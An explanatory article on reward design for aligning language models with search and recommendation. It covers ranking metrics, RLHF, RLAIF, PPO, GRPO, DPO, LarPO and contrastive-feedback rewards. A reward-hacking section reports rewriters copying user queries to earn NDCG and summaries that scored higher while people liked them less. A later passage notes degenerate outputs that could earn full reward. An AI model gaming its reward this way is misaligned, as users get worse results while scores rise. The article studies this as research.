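# Reward design for aligning large language models with search and recommendation

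## What information access tasks are, and how rewards align a language model

In an information access task, a system helps a person or a program find or use information in a collection, such as the web, a shop's catalogue or a company's files. Researchers usually distinguish search, recommendation and question answering, though *Engineering Conversational Search Systems* (2024) notes that the distinctions have become less clear. A search engine responds to a query. A recommender system often has no query and works from a record of what the user liked or did before. A question-answering system returns an answer instead of a list. The survey chapter *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback* (Ai, Dou and Zhang, 2025) counts software agents and other programs among the users of generative information retrieval systems.

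Large language models now perform many of the tasks in search and recommendation systems. They are neural networks trained to predict the next token of a text (a word or part of a word). Predicting text does not by itself make a model good at finding things for people, so developers train it further to increase a reward, which is a number given to each output. Reward design means choosing what that number measures.

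### Where language models work in search and recommendation

In a conventional search engine, a retriever fetches candidate documents from the collection, and a reranker then puts them in a better order. Many retrievers are "dense", meaning that they turn the query and every document into lists of numbers and return the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. A badly worded query can therefore keep the right document from reaching the reranker.

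Query rewriting addresses this problem. A language model turns what the user typed into a query that the retriever handles better. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter at TikTok for people who search just after watching a video. The model uses the query and the last video watched to write a more specific query, whose results feed into three successive ranking stages.

Unlike a rewriter of this kind, which finishes before the search begins, a search agent can react to the results. In *Agentic-R* (2026), the model reasons about what is still missing, issues a query, reads the returned passages, and repeats until it has enough to answer. The agent in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) also starts with the results for the original query, which avoids some unnecessary searches and shows roughly what the collection contains.

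Language models also summarize documents, for instance to write the snippet under each search result, which has to help the reader choose between results. As rerankers, they take a query and its candidates and output scores or a ranking.

A model can recommend items by generating their IDs. Developers give every item in the catalogue a semantic ID, which is a short sequence of tokens, and train the model to generate the ID of the item the user will want next. Such a model is often only the first stage of a recommendation system, and it commonly passes between a hundred and more than a thousand candidates to other rankers, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026).

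Finally, language models write answers in generative search, where the user gets prose based on retrieved documents instead of a list of links. *Beyond Pipelines* (2026) names Microsoft's Bing and Google among the services that have built this in. The retrieved documents give the model evidence, but nothing in the design forces it to say only what the evidence supports.

### Relevance, reciprocal rank and NDCG

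Relevance is the degree to which a document or item meets the need behind a query. Paid assessors can grade documents for relevance, or developers can infer it from what users do. Ai and colleagues call ratings, likes and stated satisfaction explicit feedback. Clicks, views, purchases and further queries are implicit feedback, which is evidence of preferences the user never stated. Implicit feedback is plentiful and cheap but harder to interpret, since a person may skip a good result when an earlier one has already answered the question.

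With labels in hand, one can score a ranking. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the correct item, so a correct item in fourth place earns 0.25. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, also handles several relevant items and grades of relevance. It adds up the relevance of the items in the list, discounts each by its position, and divides by the total that the best possible order would have earned:

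$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(1+i)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k \text{ of the ideal order}}$$

Here $rel_i$ is the relevance of the item at position $i$, and $k$ is the number of top positions counted. If only one item is relevant, the ideal order puts it first and has a DCG of 1, so NDCG reduces to $1/\log_2(1+\text{rank})$.

| Position of the one relevant item | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
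|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

NDCG falls more gently than reciprocal rank as relevant items move down the list. With two equally relevant items at positions 1 and 3, the list scores 1.50 against an ideal of 1.63, an NDCG of 0.92. A cutoff makes the measure drop abruptly at one point. Under NDCG@10, a relevant item adds 0.29 at position 10 and nothing at position 11.

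*SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of query rewriting, measured NDCG@10 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need evidence from more than one document. The original questions scored 0.66. Rewrites by Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model not trained for this task, scored 0.43, so these rewrites made the search results worse.

One remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good example outputs token by token. But a ranking score applies to a whole list, and token-level training improves such scores "only indirectly" (*Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*, 2026). Training on a reward requires only a way to score the model's outputs, without examples of the right ones.

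### Training with a reward, step by step

Training usually starts from a model that has gone through SFT. The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. The developer samples one or more outputs for a prompt and scores each one. An update then changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This repeats over many thousands of prompts.

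Left alone, this procedure can carry the model a long way from where it began, into outputs that the scorer never met and scores badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual goal as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\right]$$

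where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood after SFT, and $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single output the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability. If training has made an output eight times as probable and $\beta$ is 0.05, the output loses about 0.10 of its reward. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one favorite output. Its strength is a matter of judgment, since a large $\beta$ leaves the model nearly unchanged and a small one lets it chase the scorer's mistakes.

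RLHF and RLAIF differ in where the reward comes from, while PPO, GRPO and DPO are different ways of updating the model.

**RLHF**, reinforcement learning from human feedback, derives the reward from people's comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers picked the better of two summaries of a post, producing a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. The team then trained a reward model, a language model with an added layer that outputs one number, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred summary, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. If one summary scores 1 higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers it. The team used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters against this score.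 People preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to learning to rank, a method from search in which researchers had already fitted scoring functions to relevance ratings and click data.

**RLAIF**, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, keeps this procedure but replaces the labelers with a second language model, which receives the annotation guidelines as a prompt. Ai and colleagues give cost as the main motive, along with the erratic results that come from small or unreliable sets of human judgments. RLAIF is cheaper, but the policy inherits the judging model's systematic errors, whereas the errors of many different labelers might partly cancel out. In their usual form, both methods compare outputs written for the same prompt but do not compare documents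 with each other (they treat inputs "pointwise" rather than "groupwise").

**PPO**, proximal policy optimization, is the classic update rule for RLHF. It works with advantages: an advantage is how much better an output, or a token within it, turned out than expected. For each token PPO computes the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the new policy and under the policy that generated the sample, and maximizes

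$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token that helped gains nothing further once it is 1.2 times as probable as before. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) gives the reason for the clip: without a constraint, the updates become excessively large. The clip limits each single step, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model, and RLHF normally uses both. The expense of PPO lies in the word "expected". To estimate it, PPO trains a second network, the value model, typically about as large as the policy.

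**GRPO**, group relative policy optimization, drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems, with 64 sampled outputs for each question. The outputs for one prompt serve as each other's yardstick:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of output $i$ receives this advantage, and the update uses PPO's clip, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the objective. Suppose a model writes four rewrites of one query and the reward is NDCG. If the rewrites put the one relevant document at positions 1, 2, 3 and 10, the rewards are 1.00, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.29, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The advantages are 1.53, 0.10, −0.41 and −1.22. Training makes the third rewrite less probable, even though its ranking is reasonably good, because its reward is below the mean. If all four rewrites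 had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero, which *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) says happens frequently in recommendation.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging the advantages of prompts whose outputs scored almost alike, so some researchers leave the division out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leaving it out gives less weight to prompts on which nearly every output failed and a few succeeded, although the model may be able to learn the most from these prompts.

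**DPO**, direct preference optimization, does without both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the KL-penalized goal above, whose best possible policy has a known form: the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. The rescaling factor is impractical to compute, but it is the same for two outputs to one prompt, so it cancels when one compares them. What remains is a loss on pairs:

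$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\right], \qquad h_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y_i|x)$$

Here $h_w$ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred output since the reference model, and $h_l$ is the same change for the rejected one. To lower the DPO loss, the policy must favor the preferred output over the rejected one by a wider margin than the reference model does. The update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they did not include a search task in this comparison.

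Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, saw the field moving from PPO towards DPO and similar methods. Recommendation has not entirely followed, and *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning, most often GRPO, as the standard approach for models that generate item IDs, in both production and open research. Limited compute can still favour DPO. Wen and colleagues retrain their query rewriter every week and judged GRPO impractical at that pace because it computes an update from every sampled rewrite. Their DPO-style training uses only the two best and two worst rewrites or, if the user's own query beats all the rewrites, compares that query with sampled rewrites.

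### Two senses of "alignment"

In writing on AI safety, alignment concerns human values. Ji and colleagues define it as the extent to which a model's behavior reflects "human values, goals, and ethical norms", and their examples of failure are toxic language, stereotypes and invented facts. Ai and colleagues include these aims and add that a model should fit its task, so an aligned search model can also tell similar documents apart and serve a particular user.

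Most work on rewards for search and recommendation uses "alignment" in this second sense. A rewriter that gains five points of NDCG is better aligned with the retriever, but NDCG doesn't measure safety. Rewarding clicks can improve alignment in this sense while making the system less safe, since people click on harmful material too. Wen and colleagues guard against this by removing the 2% of clicked documents with the highest scores for sexual or sensitive content before they compute the reward.

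### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, when Wang and colleagues trained query rewriters on NDCG@10, the models drifted towards copying the user's query word for word. Modern retrievers already do well on the original wording, and many sensible rewrites score lower, so copying is a safe way to earn a good reward. To discourage this, they subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the output was identical to the input.

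Copying the original query may not always be a fault. Wen and colleagues train their rewriter to prefer the original query when it clearly scores higher than every sampled rewrite. Wang and colleagues object to a model that settles on copying before it has explored anything better, but their penalty is a crude way to prevent this, since the model can avoid it by changing one word.

Learned rewards are open to the same problem. As Stiennon and colleagues optimized harder against an early reward model, people at first liked the summaries better. Then their approval fell while the predicted score kept rising, until the summaries the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. A stronger KL penalty limits this but does not always prevent it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues that the penalty fails to prevent hacking when the errors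 in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not rare enough to ignore.

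## What general alignment objectives leave out in search and recommendation

A reward can measure what its designers intended and still leave out something the task requires. The usual rewards for language models score how helpful and harmless a response to a single request is. Ai and colleagues argue that search and recommendation also require a model to serve a particular user and tell similar items apart, which these scores don't measure.

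### Shared and particular objectives

Ai and colleagues describe three objectives that apply to any use of a language model: preventing harmful output, following the user's intent and keeping to ethical guidelines. All three become harder to meet when a model writes the results. A conventional search engine returned pages that people had written, so its operator could remove spam and filter keywords before anyone searched. A model composes text on request, and the text varies from one run to the next, so developers now rely mainly on training to prevent harm. Search engineers have many methods for working out what a user wants, but they cannot easily transfer them to a model whose inner workings remain obscure. On ethics, Ai and colleagues name privacy and fairness, and note that search engines drew criticism for biased exposure of political news before language models came into use. They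 also call for efficient ways to adapt a model, because cultures and groups disagree about what is appropriate.

Ai and colleagues consider personalization one of two objectives particular to information access. In a chatbot, it mostly means using the language, style and values that a person prefers. In search, it also means accounting for time, place and the application someone is using, because "train times" needs a different answer in Lyon at eight in the morning than in Osaka at midnight. A developer can describe one user in a prompt, but a recommender system also learns from which users behave alike and which items people choose together, and some of that evidence does not fit into a prompt. How to give a language model this kind of information was still an open question when Ai and colleagues wrote in January 2025.

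The other objective is fine-grained discrimination, or telling similar items apart. A large collection usually holds many documents relevant to a query, and the system has to find the most suitable ones. Ai and colleagues regard most retrieval and ranking research as an effort to do this better, and they note that developers of general-purpose models usually do not train for it.

They present the list as provisional. It has no separate entry for faithfulness to retrieved documents, for example, so that would have to fall under preventing false statements.

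### Identical summaries in a results list

In *Unsupervised Large Language Model Alignment for Information Retrieval via Contrastive Feedback*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave FLAN-T5, an openly available language model, three similar documents with the same instruction to summarize each one. The model wrote the same summary three times. In another case, the documents all reported a fall in Philippine stocks. The summaries were again identical. They were accurate but left out the reasons for the fall, which differed from report to report.

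A labeler who judges these summaries one at a time will find little wrong with them, because each is correct, short and harmless. Training a model on rewards from such judgments can even make its summaries more alike, since a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer that can be wrong.

In a results list, the same summaries are nearly useless. If only one of the three reports answers the reader's question, the reader has to open two of them on average to find it. A retriever that represents each document by its summary gives all three the same score, so it cannot rank them. This problem is common in search because the documents in a results list all match the same query, so they tend to resemble each other far more than documents that unconnected users send to a chatbot.

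### One input or several, one output or several

To explain why the usual rewards miss this, Ai and colleagues classify rewards along two lines, with terms from learning to rank. One line concerns the input. A reward is pointwise in its input if it depends on a single prompt or document, and groupwise if it depends on several. The other line concerns the computation: a reward can score each output alone, or it can compare outputs. With three similar news reports A, B and C, the combinations look like this:

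| | Depends on one input | Depends on several inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each output alone | A labeler rates one summary of report A | A program checks whether a summary of A matches A better than it matches B and C |
| Compares outputs | A labeler picks the better of two summaries of A | A labeler compares the summaries of A, B and C and marks down any that are interchangeable |

RLHF and RLAIF, as developers normally use them, belong in the left column. They usually compare two outputs, but both respond to the same prompt. GRPO also belongs there when its reward depends on only one prompt. The "group" in its name refers to several outputs for one prompt.

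Comparing several summaries of report A shows which one describes A best, but not whether it would describe reports B and C equally well. If the model finds one generic sentence that fits all three reports, that sentence can win all three comparisons.

Dong and colleagues' contrastive feedback method belongs in the right column because its reward depends on a group of similar documents. Ai and colleagues are inconsistent about its row, listing the computation as pointwise in their summary table but calling it groupwise in their text. Pointwise fits better, because the method scores each summary separately by comparing it with the documents in the group, and does not compare the summaries with each other.

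### Whether RLHF and RLAIF have failed

Ai and colleagues write that RLHF and RLAIF have been "unsuccessful so far" for the objectives particular to information access. They attribute this to the pointwise input, and consider it "difficult, if not impossible" to teach a model to write something unique to one document without comparing that document with others. They cite two works as evidence of the failure. The study by Dong and colleagues is not independent support, because its corresponding author, Qingyao Ai, is also the first author of the chapter. The other work, *Ask Optimal Questions* (2024), is by a separate group, Yoon, Kim and colleagues.

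Dong and colleagues ruled out RLHF because collecting enough human feedback would cost too much, though they granted that such feedback could be designed to reward distinctiveness. They tested RLAIF and a related method, RLCD, which prompts a model for good and bad outputs and trains a reward model on the pairs. Both methods treat one input at a time. The team applied them to summarization and to two tasks in which the model writes queries for documents. In document expansion, the queries are added to the document so that a keyword search can find it more easily. In data augmentation, they serve as training data for a dense retriever.

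| Task and measure | No further training | RLAIF | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| English summaries (Gigaword), Rouge-diff | 11.9 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| Chinese summaries (LCSTS), Rouge-diff | 22.1 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| Document expansion, NDCG@10, four sets of short documents | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.290 |
| Data augmentation, NDCG@10, eleven datasets | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.215 |

Rouge-diff is the percentage of the words found in a document but in none of its similar documents that also appear in its summary. On English summaries, both methods raised this score by more than half, to above GPT-4's 17.6. That is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that such methods are "inherently incapable" of capturing distinctiveness. But Rouge-diff doesn't penalize length, so part of the gain may come from longer summaries. On the two query-writing tasks, the methods made almost no difference. "Unsuccessful" is therefore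 a fair description of RLAIF on those tasks with 2023 models, but these results are not evidence about RLHF.

Yoon and colleagues tested neither method, and their paper reports a success. They worked on conversational search, where a question such as "Was his writing nominated for awards?" makes sense only in light of earlier turns. GPT-4 wrote several versions of each question, and a retriever searched with every version. The team preferred the versions that ranked the correct passage higher. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open model, on the best versions and then applied ordinary DPO to pairs of better and worse ones. On the TopiOCQA benchmark, the DPO step raised the average reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100, from 23.4 to 28.3. This supports the view that search benefits from additional alignment, but Ai and colleagues cite the paper for a different claim.

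The problem could come from the optimizer, the source of the feedback or the reward's input. The optimizer is the least likely cause, because Dong and colleagues used PPO with their contrastive reward and outperformed RLAIF and RLCD on nearly all their tests, and Yoon and colleagues succeeded with DPO.

The source of the feedback is a better candidate. Dong and colleagues say that existing language models judge distinctiveness poorly, and they attribute the weak results on Chinese summaries to unreliable feedback from a weak model. Their contrastive reward replaced the judging model with a retriever and also replaced one document with a group, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Testing an AI judge that sees the whole group would have separated them. The team found that a judge with 3 billion parameters took 11.3 seconds for a group of 32 documents, while the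 retriever took about 0.002 seconds, but they did not compare against a model trained on such judgments. Ai and colleagues knew of no study that had used RLAIF to rank a group of outputs, and suggest that ranking several candidates was still too hard for language models. The work they cite for this dates from 2023, and judging models have improved a great deal since.

People may also be a poor source of feedback about queries, because they do not know what a retriever responds to. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, T5-base, on questions rewritten by people and, separately, on GPT-4 rewrites chosen for their retrieval results. The average reciprocal rank (again times 100) was 35.5 with the human rewrites and 39.2 with the selected ones. This compares examples to imitate, not human preferences, and GPT-4's skill as a writer may explain part of the gap. *When should I search more*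 (2026) also hints at the problem. Its models learned to rewrite queries with retrieval performance as the only reward, and their style came to depend on the retriever used in training. With ANCE, a dense retriever, they tended to write several queries that resembled natural questions or statements. A labeler who rated queries for clarity would have no reason to favor the style that suits one retriever over the style that suits another. Research has moved toward tailoring queries to the retriever, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) treats "retriever-aware optimization" as a separate category from resolving what the user meant.

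The success of Yoon and colleagues is consistent with the claim by Ai and colleagues, even though each DPO pair compares two rewrites of the same question within one prompt. The preference between the rewrites depends on where the correct passage ranks among all the passages in the collection, so other documents affect the reward through the retriever, although the policy never sees them. A reward for discrimination therefore seems to need to depend on the competing documents, which a judge could read or a retriever could rank. People have used RLHF and RLAIF pointwise so far, but a developer could also show a labeler or a judging model several documents at once.

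Neither of the two cited works tests personalization. Pointwise input also does not explain the lack of personalization well, because a reward computed from a single prompt can still serve an individual if it also depends on who is asking. Ordinary RLHF falls short because it usually pools the choices of many labelers into a single reward model, so the policy learns what suits people on average.

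### Ranking methods in general alignment

Methods from search can also improve general alignment, which suggests that search does not need a wholly different kind of alignment. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (ICML 2025), Jin, Yoon and colleagues apply retrieval methods to alignment and report large gains on general chat and question-answering benchmarks. Their method, LarPO, treats the prompt as a query, all possible responses as the collection, and the language model as a retriever. The model picks each next token by comparing a vector for the text so far with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, much as a dense retriever compares a query with documents. The reward model acts as a reranker, since it reads the prompt and response together and returns a score. Sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward is then a search with a retriever and a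 reranker.

An experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, makes the analogy plausible. Before further training, Mistral-7B solved 47% of the problems when it chose the most likely token at each step, but 100 sampled answers included a correct one for 95% of them. After SFT and DPO, the figures were 80% and 98%. The model could already produce correct answers to most of the problems, and training largely made it rank those answers first.

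LarPO takes three things from the training of retrievers. The first is the loss function. DPO compares two responses, whereas retrievers often learn from longer lists. Jin and colleagues write $\gamma(y|x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$ for the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities, as in DPO, and put it into three ranking losses. The contrastive loss sets one preferred response against $m$ rejected ones at once. If $\Delta_i$ is the margin by which the implied reward of the preferred response exceeds that of the $i$-th rejected one, the loss comes to

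$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-\Delta_i}\right)\right]$$

With a single rejected response, this is the DPO loss. The loss they call LambdaRank sums DPO's term over pairs from a ranked list, $-\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(\gamma(y_i|x)-\gamma(y_j|x))$, where $y_1$ is the best response. It omits the original LambdaRank's weights, which are larger for pairs whose swap would change NDCG more. ListMLE, the remaining loss, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on.

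LarPO also borrows hard negatives from retrieval, where they are documents that look relevant but aren't. Jin and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K with four kinds of rejected answers. From easiest to hardest, these were an answer to an unrelated problem, an answer to a related problem, a wrong answer sampled with more randomness, and one sampled with less. The harder the negatives, the better the model did. In a separate test on chat, though, too little randomness made the responses too similar, and performance fell.

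The third borrowed idea is the candidate list. In each round, the policy generates ten responses per prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the ranking loss trains the policy on the top and bottom of the list. Responses from earlier rounds stay in the pool. In a test with DPO's loss and two new responses per round, keeping all earlier responses raised the win rate of Gemma2-2b, a small model, from 66.6% to 72.5%, with an open model as judge.

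The main results are average relative gains of 38.9% on AlpacaEval2 and 13.7% on MixEval-Hard. AlpacaEval2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 judges whether a model's answer beats a reference answer. It reports both a plain win rate and one corrected for length, because judges tend to favor long answers. MixEval-Hard has 1,000 difficult questions. The main baselines are iterative DPO, which generates new pairs in each round, and SimPO, a simplified DPO without a reference model. All the scores below are for 7-billion-parameter models and rely on the same reward model, LLM-Blender.

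| Benchmark and starting model | SimPO | Iterative DPO | LarPO, contrastive | LarPO, LambdaRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval2, length-controlled, Mistral-Base | 21.5 | 18.9 | 31.6 | 34.9 |
| AlpacaEval2, win rate, Mistral-Base | 20.8 | 16.7 | 30.8 | 37.2 |
| AlpacaEval2, length-controlled, Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 | 20.4 | 32.7 | 32.9 |
| AlpacaEval2, win rate, Mistral-Instruct | 34.8 | 24.8 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
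| MixEval-Hard, Mistral-Base | 0.347 | 0.341 | 0.409 | 0.452 |
| MixEval-Hard, Mistral-Instruct | 0.363 | 0.389 | 0.418 | 0.417 |

The 38.9% matches the average gain of the LambdaRank version over SimPO. That average combines 62% and 79% for Mistral-Base with 2.5% and 12% for Mistral-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction training. The 13.7% matches the average gain of the contrastive version over iterative DPO, based on gains of 20% and 7%. If these reconstructions are right, the two headline figures come from comparing different versions of LarPO with different baselines.

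The gains come only partly from the ranking losses. LarPO generated new responses in every round, while SimPO learned from a fixed set of preferences. LarPO also had ten responses per prompt, compared with two for iterative DPO. In a closer comparison of the losses, on an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the win rate was 41.9% with the pairwise loss and 46.2% with LambdaRank, a relative gain of about 10%, but the pairwise loss had two responses per prompt and the other losses had four. Switching to a stronger reward model, FsfairX, made a larger difference in this case than the choice of loss, raising the win rate of the contrastive version on Mistral-Instruct from 38.6% to 53.8%.

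LarPO is still evidence against the view that alignment for search requires its own optimization methods, though Ai and colleagues do not hold that view. They note that DPO resembles standard learning-to-rank losses, and they expected methods that rank whole lists of responses to outperform it. LarPO did, but RRHF, one of the methods they had named, did not. RRHF scored below DPO on AlpacaEval2, though only slightly for Mistral-Instruct, in the baseline scores that Jin and colleagues took from an earlier paper.

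The transfer does not extend to the reward's input, because LarPO ranks only responses to the same prompt. This restriction is mathematical, since the rescaling factor in DPO's implied reward cancels only when the responses share a prompt. The factors differ for summaries of two different documents, so these losses cannot compare the summaries directly. Any comparison between documents has to be made earlier, as part of labeling which of two summaries of the same document is better.

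The same limit appears in practice when negatives are ordered by difficulty. The answer to a related mathematics problem is an easy negative because it clearly answers a different problem, but the summary of a neighboring document in a results list is among the hardest because it may be accurate for both documents.

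## Rewards that compare a document with similar documents

If a summary fits one document and none of its neighbors, a search engine given the summary as a query should return that document first. *Aligning the Capabilities of Large Language Models with the Context of Information Retrieval* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced reinforcement learning from contrastive feedback (RLCF), which bases its reward on this idea, so no person or judging model has to read the competing documents. A revised paper with more baselines appeared at the information retrieval conference SIGIR in 2024.

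### Ranking documents against a response

RLCF needs a collection of documents, a language model to train, and an encoder that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Dong and colleagues used Contriever, a 110-million-parameter encoder trained without relevance labels.

For a document $d$, the encoder finds the $K$ documents in the collection whose embeddings are most similar to its own. Together with $d$, they form a group $G$, which had 32 members in the revised experiments. The language model writes a response to each document in the group, seeing only that document as it writes. The response can be a summary or a query that the document would answer. The encoder then embeds each response and ranks the whole group by similarity to it. The reward for a response $o_d$ depends on the position of its own document:

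$$\text{GRR}(o_d) = \frac{\lambda}{\text{rank of } d \text{ in } G \text{ by similarity to } o_d}$$

Dong and colleagues call this the group-wise reciprocal rank and set the scaling constant $\lambda$ to 10. In the first version, they called it Batched-MRR and left out the constant. Ranking a group takes less compute than ranking a collection of millions of documents. It approximates the full ranking closely for $d$, because the documents most likely to outrank $d$ are already in the group. The approximation is less accurate for the other members, because their nearest neighbors may be outside the group.

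Suppose a group contains four reports, A to D, on a fall in Philippine stocks. The model's summary of report B has a similarity of 0.82 to A, 0.79 to B, 0.64 to C and 0.51 to D. Report B ranks second, so the reward is $\lambda/2$, or 5. If the model adds a reason for the fall that appears only in B, B may overtake A, which would double the reward to 10.

The reward also discourages repetition, although it never compares two summaries. If the model writes the same sentence for all four reports, the encoder produces the same ranking each time. The four reports take ranks one to four in that ranking, so their rewards are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, which average 5.2 whatever the sentence is. If each summary's own report ranks first, the average is 10. In a group of 32 reports, repeating one sentence gives an average of only 1.3.

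The full reward subtracts the usual penalty for drifting from the original model:

$$R(d, o_d) = \text{GRR}(o_d) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_d|d)}{\pi_{ref}(o_d|d)}$$

PPO then trains the model to increase this reward. The drift penalty matters more here than in RLHF, where the reward model also judges the writing, because here it is the only term that keeps the summaries short and readable. A response that copied the opening of the document would probably rank its own document first and earn the full 10, and an ungrammatical string of names might too.

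### What the comparison costs

Detailed human feedback on summaries is expensive even when annotators don't compare documents. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) cites a cost of more than $30,000 for feedback on 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. At that rate, feedback on one group of 32 summaries would cost more than $470.

A person or model that checks each of 32 responses against each of 32 documents has to assess 1,024 pairs, and a judging model has to process the document's text again for each pair. The encoder processes each document and response only once, and comparing their embeddings afterwards takes almost no time. The documents do not change during training, so a developer can also store and reuse their embeddings.

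The encoder's speed advantage grows with the size of the judge. A 7-billion-parameter judge took 50.9 seconds for a group of 32 and needed 14.3 GB of additional GPU memory, compared with 0.25 GB for the encoder. The timings overstate the advantage of the design itself, since even the 3-billion-parameter judge was 27 times as large as the encoder.

Dong and colleagues describe RLCF as unsupervised. The reward needs no labels, but in the first version the prompts for the language model included a few examples from human-labeled data.

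### Results for summaries

The experiments used FLAN-T5 models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters for English, and BELLE, with 7 billion parameters, for Chinese. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The training documents came from Gigaword, a collection of English news, and LCSTS, a collection of short Chinese texts. Both hold millions of documents, so most texts have close neighbors.

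Rouge-diff, the team's measure of distinctiveness, has the following formula, where $S(\cdot)$ is the set of different words in a text and $N_d$ is the set of documents similar to $d$:

$$\text{Rouge-diff}(o_d) = \frac{|S(o_d) \cap (S(d) \setminus S(N_d))|}{|S(d) \setminus S(N_d)|}$$

If 20 words in a report appear in none of the similar reports, and its summary uses four of those words, the score is 20%. A summary that copied the whole report would score 100%. Every word also counts equally, so the reporter's name counts as much as the reason prices fell.

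In the first version, Dong and colleagues compared the models before and after RLCF on 2,048 documents, using the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 for English:

| Collection and measure | Before RLCF | After RLCF |
|---|---|---|
| LCSTS (Chinese), Rouge-diff | 22.1 | 33.7 |
| LCSTS (Chinese), reciprocal rank × 100 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Gigaword (English), Rouge-diff | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| Gigaword (English), reciprocal rank × 100 | 70.9 | 72.7 |

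Reciprocal rank, which the training was meant to raise, rose by less than two points in both languages. LCSTS left little room for improvement. A summary scores at most 0.5 when its own document is not ranked first, so an average of 0.889 means at least 78% of the summaries already retrieved their own document first. Rouge-diff nevertheless rose by half, though longer summaries may again explain part of this gain.

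The revised paper added the comparison with RLAIF and RLCD. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2024) is "contrastive" because it pairs good outputs with bad ones, rather than comparing documents. It uses these pairs because outputs that differ more give cleaner preference labels.

Dong and colleagues report that RLCF clearly outperformed both baselines, RLAIF and RLCD, in the revised tests. The size of the advantage is less certain because the scores vary greatly with the setup. On Gigaword, both baselines in the revised paper have Rouge-diff scores well above the 14.3 that RLCF reached in the first version from almost the same starting point. This comparison is loose because the two versions used separate random samples of test documents, and the first trained its larger models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. Still, it suggests that the details of training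 can matter as much as the choice of reward.

Three doctoral students also compared sets of summaries for 200 groups of four similar documents, without knowing which model had written which set. In the first version of the paper, they judged only which set better distinguished the documents, while in the revised version they also considered whether the summaries were correct and concise. They preferred the RLCF models to those without RLCF training and found them about as good as GPT-4, which was slightly ahead in Chinese. This is better evidence than Rouge-diff that the added details were useful. However, the students gave one overall verdict per group, so a gain in distinctiveness could hide a loss in accuracy. They also did not compare RLCF with RLAIF or RLCD.

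### Results for retrieval

Distinctive text should also help a search engine. The team tested this on BEIR, a benchmark of retrieval datasets from medicine, finance, science and other fields, although the RLCF training used only documents from Gigaword and LCSTS.

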